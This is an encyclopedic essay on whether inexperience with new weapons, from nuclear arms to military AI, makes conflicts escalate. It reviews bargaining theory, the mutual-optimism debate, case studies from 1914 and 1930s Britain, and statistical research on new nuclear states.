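# Inexperience with new military technology as a cause of conflict escalation

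## What the claim says and what counts as experience

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Political scientists and military planners have proposed many causes for it, including inexperience with a weapon. A state that has just acquired a weapon, or two rivals that have never seen it used against each other, may let a dispute grow where governments with long experience of it would have held back. Most of the research concerns nuclear weapons, but later work has applied the idea to cyber operations, armed drones and military uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

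The claim has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that newcomers to a weapon escalate more. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the American research organisation RAND, argues that new nuclear powers are more likely than established ones to make catastrophic errors. It gives several reasons. New nuclear powers lack doctrine and practice in handling nuclear forces. Some have behaved provocatively soon after acquiring nuclear weapons, which suggests that their leaders overrate what the weapons can deter. New nuclear powers also lack a second-strike capability at first (the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack), so in a crisis they may feel that they must use their weapons or lose them.

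That last reason has little to do with inexperience, because an experienced government with a small, vulnerable arsenal would feel the same pressure. But new nuclear states tend to be both inexperienced and poorly armed, so when one escalates, historians cannot easily tell which condition led it to escalate.

In the weak form, newness makes misjudgement more likely, but not in any particular direction. A government may escalate because it thinks its new weapon will decide a war in a week, or hold back because it doubts the weapon will work at all. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, argues that a new capability should affect escalation only so far as it changes what governments believe about how their adversaries would perform in battle. That argument is compatible with a change in either direction. In statistical terms, the strong form is about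 the average and the weak form is about the spread. The weak form is easier to believe but much less useful for forecasting.

The strong form of the claim also needs a comparison. Newcomers might escalate more than long-standing owners of the weapon, more than they themselves did before they had it, or more than they will twenty years later. These comparisons can give different results. For example, a state that was already quarrelsome before it got the bomb will look reckless beside the old nuclear powers, even if the bomb has not changed its behaviour.

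### Escalation and its kinds

An increase in violence is escalation only if at least one side sees it as crossing a threshold between kinds of force. Both sides may recognise the threshold and expect each other to treat it as significant, or it may matter to only one of them. *Dangerous Thresholds* gives two examples from the American war against Japan. The first firebombing of Tokyo did more damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet both governments saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. The submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from almost nothing until it had wrecked the Japanese economy, but no single sinking marked a new phase of the war.

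Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line, as Germany did in World War I when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of strangling the British war economy. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts intentionally but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In 1995, for example, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a target in western Bosnia because they suited the job, but Serb leaders saw the first use of such missiles in that conflict as a major escalation. Escalation is accidental when it results from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake, and the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night.

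Inexperience could contribute to deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. A leader who overrates a new weapon may escalate deliberately, believing it will protect him from the consequences. A planner who has never seen a rival react to the weapon may unknowingly cross the rival's threshold for escalation, and a poorly trained crew may fire at the wrong target. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and training, discipline and sound rules of engagement against accidents. These remedies can conflict, because measures meant to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, while steps meant to reassure him may signal a reluctance to fight and so tempt him to push further.

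Real cases do not always fit the definitions neatly. In Johnson's example, a third party tampers with a state's nuclear command systems under a false flag. The victim mistakes the intrusion for the start of an enemy strike and deliberately responds to something its supposed enemy did not do.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorization. If so, there is little historical support for the argument that inexperienced crews could blunder into a major war that no government wanted. Inexperience probably does most of its harm either below the level of war or by leading policymakers to choose war based on a bad estimate.

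### What experience can mean

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz 2009) is a statistical study that measures experience in years of possession, the easiest kind of experience to count. But a country may learn very little from possession alone, because a weapon can stay in storage for thirty years while the officers who were meant to learn from it retire.

Using a weapon in combat teaches a military whether it works and what it does to an enemy. The United States, the oldest nuclear power, has almost none of the combat experience that would matter most. It dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, on a country that had no nuclear weapons. A major war between nuclear-armed states has never happened, as a separate RAND report excerpted by the news site OODA Loop points out, so every nuclear power is inexperienced by this measure.

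Training and exercises can partly substitute for experience. They teach crews to handle the weapon, and *Dangerous Thresholds* credits them with lowering the risk of accidents. But the improvement has limits. The same study cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who documented a string of accidents in American nuclear forces during the Cold War, despite great official concern for safety. Exercises also cannot show how a real rival would interpret the weapon, because colleagues play the rival.

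Living through a crisis is a separate kind of experience, because a government can own a weapon for decades without ever believing that the other side was about to use one. *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, an article on the prospect of a nuclear-armed Iran, distinguishes experience with nuclear weapons from the experience of fear in a nuclear crisis, and treats both as calming influences on a new nuclear power.

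The easiest kind of experience to get is watching others fight. Any military can do this, and armies that have never flown an attack drone in war have had years to study those that have. But observers see the results and rarely the decisions behind them. They also see the weapon used against someone else's enemy, who may have had poorer defences than their own enemy or reacted differently under pressure.

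It also matters who lacks the experience. A state can have experience that its leader lacks, because armies keep files and doctrines while elections and coups bring in inexperienced leaders. In July 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, wanted above all to keep Britain out of the war. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, only the German army could have explained to him that mobilising against France meant marching into Belgium, which would activate Britain's treaty commitment to defend Belgium.

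Operators' experience is distinct from leaders' experience. In August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against North Vietnamese attacks that never took place, and Washington responded with air strikes. It is impossible to say whether more experienced crews would have interpreted the signs better, but the case shows that operators' mistakes can lead national leaders to use force.

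In other cases, what is missing is experience of how a particular rival will react. The cruise missiles used in 1995 were new to the Bosnian war, but the US Navy had fired them at Iraq four years earlier. American planners knew what the missile did. They had no experience of how these opponents would respond to it, and knowing the missile better would not have helped with that. The Korean War is a graver example. In 1950 Beijing tried to signal that it would intervene if United Nations forces kept moving north. The signal was too subtle, Washington missed it, and Beijing did not realise that Washington had missed it. Both governments had plenty of experience of war, but not of each other in that position.

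### New owners and new weapons

Most of the statistical evidence on inexperience comes from new nuclear states, and there are good reasons not to apply it directly to AI. A new nuclear state lacks experience with a weapon that other states have had for years, whereas frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, is new to everyone. Neither the United States nor China has used it against an equal.

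A state that builds its first nuclear bomb can study the doctrines and crises of states that have had the bomb for decades. It also inherits an established threshold between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Johnson quotes, observed in 1965 that people drew this line sharply and that it had tended to grow stronger with time. The new nuclear state's rivals may also have enough experience to compensate for its inexperience. *Dangerous Thresholds* advises the United States to make its statements about thresholds more explicit when it faces a new nuclear power, and to balance its threats with assurances. When a weapon is new to both sides, neither is in a position to do this for the other. Each side may not even know how it would respond to an attack itself. RAND's analysts doubted that American leaders could say how they would respond to the destruction of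 US satellites until it happened.

This suggests that a weapon new to everyone is the more dangerous case, but other differences between nuclear weapons and AI complicate that conclusion. Everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does, and a leader who has come close to using one has something definite to fear. AI's effect on a battle is uncertain and mostly invisible, so it may not embolden or sober leaders in the same way. Experience with a bomb can also accumulate because the weapon stays much the same for decades, while software can change enough in a year to make last year's experience misleading. Johnson adds that AI may create new rungs on the escalation ladder, the Cold War image of conflict as a climb from one level of force to the next. If he is right, some of the steps that matter will have no nuclear precedent.

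The nearest nuclear parallel is the start of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both still learning about nuclear weapons. This is a single case, so it can't be analyzed with a regression.

Inexperience could lead to escalation in four ways. Rivals may disagree about who would win because nobody has seen the weapon tested between evenly matched opponents. Leaders may not yet have been through a crisis frightening enough to teach them restraint. The two sides may not agree on which uses of the new weapon would count as escalation. And people may rely on the technology where it fails or ignore it where it works.

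### Militarized disputes and reciprocation

To test the claim across many crises, researchers need a list of disputes and a way to tell which ones escalated. They usually use the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which records cases between 1816 and 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. According to *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019), coders group incidents into one dispute if they share participants, a location and at least one issue, and occur no more than six months apart. About 85 per cent of disputes have one state on each side. Coders also grade hostility from 1 (no militarized action) through threats, displays and uses of force to 5 (war).

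Reciprocation means answering a militarized threat or act with one's own. If a state masses troops on a border, its neighbour reciprocates by massing troops too, but not by sending a note of protest. Scholars use the rate of reciprocation to measure readiness to escalate, because a dispute is less likely to escalate when only one side acts. Using this measure, Horowitz finds that new nuclear states reciprocate challenges more often and have their own challenges reciprocated more often, and that the effect reverses over time.

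Reciprocation is a rough measure of escalation. An answer in kind need not be escalation. When the Allies replied to German gas attacks with gas of their own, neither side saw this as much of a further step, according to *Dangerous Thresholds*. The coding also does not separate grave disputes from trivial ones very well. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014*, note that threats during the Cuban Missile Crisis could have led to global war, while some of the armed clashes in their data began when goats and mules crossed a border. They left reciprocation out of their dataset and warn users who construct it to be extremely careful. They give the example of the La Plata War of 1851–52 between Brazil and Argentina. Coders cannot tell who fired first in a battle, so by convention they enter the state with the lower country number as the initiator.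 Brazil has the lower number, so a war with six battles would appear as a dispute to which Argentina never responded.

Other critics doubt that the dataset entries measure what theorists use them to measure. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, reexamined the datasets that scholars use to study coercive threats by democracies and found few successful threats, and few threats of any kind. If many "challenges" in the data involve no threat, a state's response to one is weak evidence of its resolve. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that studies of nuclear weapons and conflict have produced mixed results because they overlook indirect conflict.

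These gaps are worse for newer technology. Maoz and colleagues define a dispute by overt, government-sanctioned acts, which leaves out most secret cyber operations. The records also stop in 2014, before the present generation of military AI.

It would count against the strong form of the claim if new owners of a weapon reciprocated no more often than old ones, or if their rate stayed level over time. A high rate that later falls would fit the claim without proving it, because other things change after a state acquires a weapon. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) finds more low-level conflict, though not more war, between pairs of states in which only one side has nuclear weapons, and attributes this to states expanding their interests once they have the bomb. A government that wants more will get into more quarrels, however well it understands its weapons. For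 the evidence to favour inexperience over that explanation, the extra quarrels should fade as the government learns, even while its wider interests remain.

The weak form would be less plausible if newcomers judged a weapon's effects, and their rivals' reactions, about as accurately as veterans do. Counts of disputes cannot show whether they do. Researchers would have to use archives, war games or experiments to find out what people believed beforehand, and compare those beliefs with what happened.

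## How an untested weapon makes rivals disagree about who would win

A government's beliefs about a new weapon help determine what it will accept in a dispute instead of going to war. The standard account, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), starts from the observation that war harms both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever the war would have decided. An explanation of a war between sensible governments therefore has to include why they failed to find such an agreement. One side's strength, or both sides' desire for the same province, isn't enough to explain that failure.

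Power affects who gets the better settlement but not how likely war is, according to an essay on the bargaining approach from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC 2025). A state with a devastating weapon can demand more, and a rival that recognises the weapon's power will concede more, so that power alone need not lead to war. War becomes more likely when the two governments judge the weapon differently.

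### The bargaining range

Suppose that two states, A and B, are disputing a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins all of it otherwise. War also inflicts losses of cA on A and cB on B, both measured in shares of the territory. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A on average, so A will accept any settlement that gives it at least that share. B can expect 1 − p − cB from fighting, so it will let A have any share up to p + cB. Both sides prefer every settlement between p − cA and p + cB to a war. This bargaining range has a width of cA + cB, so greater losses from war leave more room for a deal.

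Fearon illustrates the idea with two people dividing $100. They can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them, so every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off. But if each is certain of winning, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no division of $100 gives both $80.

To allow for disagreement, replace p with two estimates. Let pA be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and pB be B's estimate of A's chance. A now insists on at least pA − cA, and B will concede at most pB + cB. A settlement exists only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum, which means:

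pA − pB ≤ cA + cB

Rivals can therefore disagree about who would win while a deal both prefer to war still exists. Mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than one, exists whenever pA exceeds pB. It eliminates the bargaining range only when the gap between pA and pB exceeds the combined costs of war. So an untested weapon should do the most harm in disputes where both sides expect the costs of war to be small compared with what they stand to gain, because even a modest disagreement about the weapon can then rule out a settlement.

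### A worked example

In a hypothetical dispute over territory, state A has a new weapon, and A's chance of winning a war against state B equals the weapon's success rate. A believes the rate is 0.8, B believes it is 0.4, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting. A therefore wants at least 0.7 of the territory and B will give up at most 0.5, so no deal is acceptable to both.

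Now suppose that A reasons as though it had already seen eight successes in ten trials, and B as though it had seen four in ten. Both then watch 30 real trials, of which 18 succeed. A's tally becomes 26 successes in 40, or 0.65, and B's becomes 22 in 40, or 0.55. A will now settle for 0.55 and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can make a deal.

After n shared trials, the gap between the two estimates is 4/(10 + n), and ten trials are just enough to make a deal possible. The number of successes affects the terms of the deal but not the gap, so a weapon that failed every public trial would narrow the disagreement as much as one that never missed. But the sides have to count the same trials and agree that the results still apply, which they may not if a software update has made the old record obsolete. The number of trials needed also depends on how firmly the sides hold their opinions. If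 each opinion had the weight of a hundred trials, a deal would require a hundred shared trials.

A secret test is much less useful. If A runs the same 30 trials in private, with the same 18 successes, its own estimate falls to 0.65 but B's stays at 0.4. A wants at least 0.55 and B still offers no more than 0.5, so there is still no deal. A better result would widen the disagreement, because 27 successes would raise A's estimate to 0.875 and leave B's unchanged. The secret test makes a deal possible only if it produces 16 successes or fewer. Announcing a good result would not persuade B, because B knows that A would gain by announcing one whatever happened in the test.

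Shared pessimism has the opposite effect. Suppose A thinks its weapon will probably fail and gives itself a 0.4 chance of winning, while B fears the weapon and gives A 0.8. A would settle for 0.3 and B would concede up to 0.9. The range of settlements both would accept is three times as wide as if they agreed on the odds.

| Illustration | A's estimate | B's estimate | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Deal? |
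|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | No |
| 30 trials seen by both, 18 successes | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 30 trials seen only by A, 18 successes | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | No |
| Both sides pessimistic | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Yes |

An untested weapon can therefore make a settlement harder or easier to reach, as the weak form of the claim about inexperience implies. But a wider spread of opinion can also raise the average risk of war. Suppose experienced rivals' estimates never differ by more than 0.1, while inexperienced rivals' estimates always differ by 0.4 and are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If the combined costs of war are 0.2, the experienced rivals always have a deal available and the inexperienced ones lack one half the time. Pessimism in one dispute doesn't offset optimism in another, because rivals who can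 already settle gain little from a wider choice of settlements. Inexperience could thus cause more wars on average without making leaders overconfident in general. This holds only when the costs of war are fairly low. If they were 0.5, even the inexperienced rivals would always have a deal.

Fearon mentions that a new technology could also restrain governments by making total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. Leaders who care above all about their state's survival would then find war less attractive, even if their average prospects had not changed.

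### Can sensible rivals both be optimistic?

In the worked example, A and B begin with different opinions and keep them until they see evidence. Scholars disagree about whether rational governments could disagree in this way. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Blainey blamed the disagreement on national moods and on leaders who surround themselves with yes-men, so his explanation relies on irrationality.

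Fearon considers other sources of disagreement. One government may know something the other doesn't, or analysts in different countries may study the same weapons and tactics and reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Under a strict definition of rationality, only a difference in information can explain disagreement, because two perfectly rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. Fearon therefore attributes disagreement caused by complexity to bounded rationality, meaning a limited ability to work through a hard problem.

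With an untested weapon, complexity is probably the more common source of disagreement. Two general staffs can know a weapon's exact range and speed and still not know what it will do to an army like their own. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, built a model that allows for such disagreement. Its two nations have noncommon priors, which are opinions that differ from the outset, as Smith and Stam (2006) explain in a reply to critics. In the model, later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. That makes sense if a long war gives both sides more evidence about each other and so brings their opinions closer, as the 30 shared trials do.

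The critics, Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, accept in *The Common Priors Assumption* (2005) that such models are mathematically consistent, but reject Smith and Stam's reasons for abandoning the usual assumption that rivals start from the same opinion. Their more famous objection is to mutual optimism itself, and *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) introduces it with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If Alice considered only her own roll, she would play with a four, five or six. But she knows that Bob would also refuse to play with a low number, so if he agrees he must have at least a four, and her own four can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a five or a six. Bob reasons the same way, so a five is a bad bet too. That leaves only sixes, but two sixes tie and both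 players lose the fee, so neither should ever agree to play.

Fey and Ramsay prove that private information never leads rational rivals to war if the rivals start from a common opinion, war is costly and public, and either side can obtain a settlement instead of fighting. This is because each side should treat the other's willingness to fight as bad news about its own chances.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that governments usually have to make offers without knowing how strong their opponent is. To apply their model to the worked example, suppose that only A knows whether its weapon works. If it works, A would win with probability 0.8, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.4. B makes one offer. An offer of 0.7 will satisfy A in either case, while an offer of 0.3 will satisfy A only if the weapon doesn't work. B does better on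 average with the low offer unless it thinks the weapon has more than a two-thirds chance of working. So if B puts that chance at 60 per cent, it will make the low offer and accept a 60 per cent risk of war.

In this case the two sides' estimates are close enough for a deal. A wants 0.7, and B would concede up to 0.74 to avoid a certain war. But B risks war because it hopes to concede less. So rivals can go to war over an untested weapon even when their disagreement is smaller than their combined losses from fighting.

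Fey and Ramsay had already objected to models of this kind. They argued that once A rejects the low offer, B learns that the weapon works and would want to make a better offer, so war breaks out only because the model doesn't let B make one. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if A might have any of several levels of strength, B can still be optimistic after a rejection. They also show that if B could always prevent war by reopening talks, it would never need to concede anything, and A would be stuck with terms it liked less than war. Real governments can't always stop an opponent who has decided to attack. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay then examined models in which either side can start a war, and found that war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

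Slantchev and Tarar are more convincing about crises, since history offers few examples of a settlement that either side can impose on the other. But Fey and Ramsay's point is good advice when a disagreement rests on secrets. If B knows that A has been testing its weapon in private, A's readiness to fight ought to worry B. The point is less persuasive when the two sides simply judge the weapon differently. In the first worked example, neither side has a secret. A already knows that B rates the weapon at 0.4 and thinks B is wrong, so A learns nothing when B refuses to give way. Fey and Ramsay claim that their result still holds under some errors of reasoning, such as ignoring bad news, and under differences in priors that are equivalent to those errors. They also identify conditions in which the result fails.

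### Why a state may hide a new capability

Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War shows why a weapon's owner might choose not to demonstrate it, even when disagreement about the weapon prevents a settlement that both sides want. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan's army was relatively untested, and few people outside the country, apart from its British allies, knew how much a decade of reform had improved it. Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia refused them because it didn't think Japan would dare to attack.

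Japan's leaders could not convince the Russians that they were underestimating the Japanese army. Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the army's quality, and a convincing account of how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. So Japan attacked, and won. This is a better example than most of inexperience leading to war, although the inexperience that mattered was that of Russia's leaders, who had never seen the Japanese army fight a European power.

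Disclosure is even more damaging for some weapons. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that a new tank still works after the enemy has learned about it, but some capabilities depend almost entirely on secrecy. In the 1960s, American forces became very good at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. US leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would build quieter submarines. A spy ring then revealed it, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the tracking ability it had lost.

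If a government keeps such a capability secret, its rival can't take it into account. If it claims to have the capability but gives no evidence, the rival will probably suspect a bluff, and if it offers proof, the rival can start work on a countermeasure. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it with something similar and when they doubt that the adversary can respond effectively. So they will tend to hide capabilities that are unique and easy to counter. A rival is also likely to know least about a unique capability, because it has nothing similar to judge it by.

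Governments can sometimes show what a weapon does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were a real and growing threat, while apparently feeding them false information about the technology. According to Green and Long, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure in 1988. But rivals know that governments disclose things selectively. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can reveal part of a capability to make its competitors waste money on defences against it. A sensible rival will therefore discount what it sees. Appearances can mislead even without deception. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with missiles and antennae crowded onto their decks, looked more formidable than better American ships that stored their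 missiles inside the hull.

Secrecy can also leave a state inexperienced with its own weapon. Holmes argues that a weapon is likely to underperform if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players may not learn what a secret capability is and have to trust that it will work. One American war-gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". A government that plans this way may overestimate its weapon as much as its rival underestimates it.

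Direct evidence that secrecy leads to conflict is hard to collect. Bas and Schub, whose work Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* summarises, studied secret alliances instead of secret weapons. They argue that Austria-Hungary and Serbia had different expectations about whether Germany would get involved in the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, and that this made the crisis worse. The study may understate the effect because its data omit alliances that are still secret. The comparison with untested weapons is also imperfect, because allies can know the terms of their alliance, but even a weapon's makers may not know how it will perform.

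### Quick offensives in 1914

By 1914 no two great powers in western Europe had fought each other since 1871, and their armies had since acquired magazine rifles, quick-firing artillery and modern machine guns. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued in a 1984 article that European leaders mistakenly believed attackers would win quickly, a belief he called the "cult of the offensive". In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, published the same year, Jack Snyder traced the French, German and Russian war plans partly to the interests of the general staffs, which gained prestige and independence from planning to attack. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera treats false optimism as a general cause of war, whether leaders overestimate their chance of winning or underestimate the losses they would suffer.

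Each illusion would shrink the bargaining range. If both sides expect to win, the gap between their estimates grows, and if both expect a short war, they expect lower costs, which leaves less to offset that gap. A belief in the advantage of striking first shrinks the range further. Suppose A would win with probability pf if it attacked first and ps if it attacked second. A peaceful settlement must then give each side enough to make a surprise attack unattractive, which is impossible if pf − ps is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war, cA + cB. Fearon doubts that the range had disappeared in 1914, but he thinks the belief in striking first had narrowed it so much that a few mobilisation orders, meant partly as signals, were enough to commit Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia to war.

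There is some striking evidence of mutual optimism in Debs (2020), *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, which notes that when Russia ordered general mobilisation, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. But the Germans may have celebrated for another reason. Fearon describes how anxious the German chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, was that Germany should not look like the aggressor, and Russia's mobilisation helped him avoid that.

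Inexperience poorly explains the timing of the First World War. As Fearon points out, Europe's leaders had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. European officers had also watched trenches, barbed wire and machine guns being used in the Russo-Japanese War, and many of them concluded that determined infantry could still win by attacking, since the Japanese had done so. In the worked example, both sides count successes and failures the same way, but the armies before 1914 drew whatever lessons suited their doctrines from the same battles.

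Other critics doubt that there was much of an illusion. Herwig (2011) argues in *Military Doomsday Machine* that small groups of men in each capital deliberately chose war for reasons of realpolitik. Keir Lieber went further in a 2007 article on the new history of the war, arguing that German leaders did not count on a quick victory and knew the war could be long and bloody. If Lieber is right, 1914 is hardly a case of inexperience, whereas Van Evera's account combines inexperience with military organisations that had little wish to be corrected.

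### The bomber in the 1930s

British leaders in the 1930s also overestimated an untested weapon, but the error made them more cautious. They had little evidence to work from. German airships and aeroplanes had killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War, and planners estimated what a much larger air force could do from the casualties in the later raids. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told Parliament that the bomber would always get through. By 1937 officials expected a German air offensive to last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure twice as many, as Richard Titmuss recorded in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the entire Second World War.

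In terms of the bargaining model, the British overestimated the harm a war would do them, so they were willing to concede more to avoid one. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Fear of bombing was only one reason. Britain also had a small army and had not finished rearming, and few voters wanted another war like the last. The fear was largely mistaken, because in 1938 the German air force existed mainly to support the army, and from bases in Germany it could not have bombed Britain as heavily as the British expected.

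The 1930s probably differed from 1914 because British ministers thought mostly about what enemy bombers would do to London. In 1914, on Van Evera's account, each government overrated what its own offensive would do to the enemy. British ministers in the 1930s also overrated their own bombers, but before the war this overconfidence mattered less than their fear of the enemy's. In 1941 the Butt Report, an official review of photographs, found that only about a third of the British crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

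Caution on one side doesn't guarantee peace. If A realises that B overestimates the damage a war would do, A may keep demanding more until B decides that it has conceded enough. The British reached that point in 1939, after Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands and then attacked Poland. They still expected to be bombed, and in the first days of September they moved about 1.5 million people, most of them children, out of the cities.

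## What the record of new nuclear states shows

Nuclear weapons allow a fairer test than cases like 1914 and the 1930s, which can be picked to suit either side of the argument. Researchers know roughly when each state acquired nuclear weapons and have a list of its disputes before and after. In 2009 Horowitz used such records to study whether the length of time a state has had nuclear weapons affects how it and its opponents behave in militarized disputes.

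He used several statistical models to identify the higher rates of reciprocation among new nuclear states and their opponents, and the later reversal. He illustrated these results with cases. He contrasts this pattern with a static view, in which nuclear weapons affect conflict in the same way from the first year to the fiftieth.

### What a reversal means

A simplified model with invented numbers shows the pattern. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons answers half of the challenges it receives. For a state that has had nuclear weapons for T years, let the log-odds of an answer (the logarithm of the chance that it answers divided by the chance that it doesn't) be:

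0.4 − 0.02T

Suppose a state responds to 60 per cent of challenges when it first acquires nuclear weapons, 50 per cent after 20 years and 40 per cent after 40 years, while a state without them responds to 50 per cent. A researcher who recorded only whether a state had nuclear weapons, and whose data covered the 40 years evenly, would conclude that they made no difference. A study that finds no effect of possession therefore doesn't refute Horowitz, because it may have averaged the higher response rates of new nuclear states with the lower rates of experienced ones.

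The results also depend on how a researcher assumes the effect changes over time. If the true effect lasted ten years and then vanished, a straight line fitted to fifty years of data would still slope down past zero. Long-standing nuclear powers would then appear less prone to conflict than non-nuclear states, even if there were no difference between them.

A reciprocated dispute can also fall far short of war. Suppose a state receives ten challenges and answers five. After it gets the bomb, it receives four and answers three. Its rate of reciprocation has risen from 50 to 75 per cent, but the number of disputes in which both sides act has fallen from five to three. Horowitz's finding is about what happens after a challenge has been issued, so it could be correct even if nuclear weapons had made the world more peaceful.

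Half of the result concerns how opponents behave, which the newcomer's inexperience can't directly explain. The opponent decides whether to answer a new nuclear state's challenge, and it may have had nuclear weapons for decades or have none. Perhaps opponents doubt the newcomer's threats because they have never faced it in a nuclear crisis, or resist because it demands more than it used to. The bargaining model would account for both halves of the result if the new owner thinks its bomb has earned it a better deal and its opponents think the bomb has changed very little. In that case, inexperience affects both sides, and an established nuclear power could contribute as much to the conflict as the new one.

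### Does the bomb make states fight more?

Most other studies measure only whether a state has nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, found that the weapons raise a state's diplomatic status without much affecting whether it fights. The bargaining model would predict this if everyone recognised the bomb's value. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reproduced the status estimate from Gartzke and Jo's data and code, but they did not check the conflict estimate, which matters more here.

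Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and likewise found that nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises occur, but that opponents of nuclear states show restraint in using violence. This can be consistent with Horowitz's finding that new nuclear states meet more resistance, since an opponent can mobilise its troops in response to a threat without firing on anyone. Beardsley and Asal's result also concerns nuclear states in general, and most of the years in such data belong to states that were no longer new to nuclear weapons.

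A post on the political science site Good Authority makes a simpler comparison, between the yearly rates of militarized disputes with and without the bomb for the nine states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2001. The rate fell in China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain, in several cases by a lot. It rose in the Soviet Union and South Africa, though the Soviet rate without the bomb is based on only four years at the start of the Cold War. The United States had nuclear weapons throughout, so it has no rate without them to compare. The pattern was the same for disputes that each state started, though perhaps a little weaker.

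These falls are weaker evidence against Horowitz than they look, because a state's average can fall after it gets the bomb even if its disputes rise at first. For example, a state might average two disputes a year before it gets the bomb, three in each of its first five nuclear years, and one in each of the next twenty-five. Its average over all thirty nuclear years is 1.33, which is below two even though the first five were its worst.

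Pakistan's record is harder to reconcile with the claim that inexperience with nuclear weapons leads to conflict. It had no usable weapon before the late 1980s, so all of its nuclear years in data ending in 2001 are early ones, yet its rate of disputes fell. South Africa is the only other state whose nuclear years in the data, 1982 to 1990, are all early. Its rate rose, as the claim predicts, but it was then fighting in Angola and Namibia, in wars that had begun before it had a bomb. Beyond these dispute counts, an IGCC essay cites research on both states which suggests that nuclear weapons can fuel military aggression, though it notes that other scholars disagree.

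### The years before the bomb

The most dangerous time may come before a state has any nuclear weapons, according to *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012), which compared nuclear weapons programmes with the onset of militarized conflict between 1945 and 2001. The closer a state gets to the bomb, the greater the risk that another state will attack it, especially over territory. Once it has the bomb, the risk drops sharply, although not below the risk for states that never tried to build one. Beardsley and Asal also found that states with weapons programmes are more prone to crises.

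Inexperience with the weapon is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the danger comes before the state has finished building a bomb. Sobek and colleagues attribute it to the coming shift in power. Rivals see that they will soon have to bargain from a weaker position, and building a bomb takes long enough for them to settle old grievances by force first. The risk of attack then falls when the state first acquires the bomb, which is when the strong form of the claim predicts trouble.

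Because of this finding, the choice of baseline also matters. A researcher who compares a state's first nuclear years with the few years before them will find that the bomb reduced tension, but the same years may look tense compared with the years before the programme began. If a dispute that started during the programme continues after the first test, an analyst could easily blame it on the new owner's inexperience.

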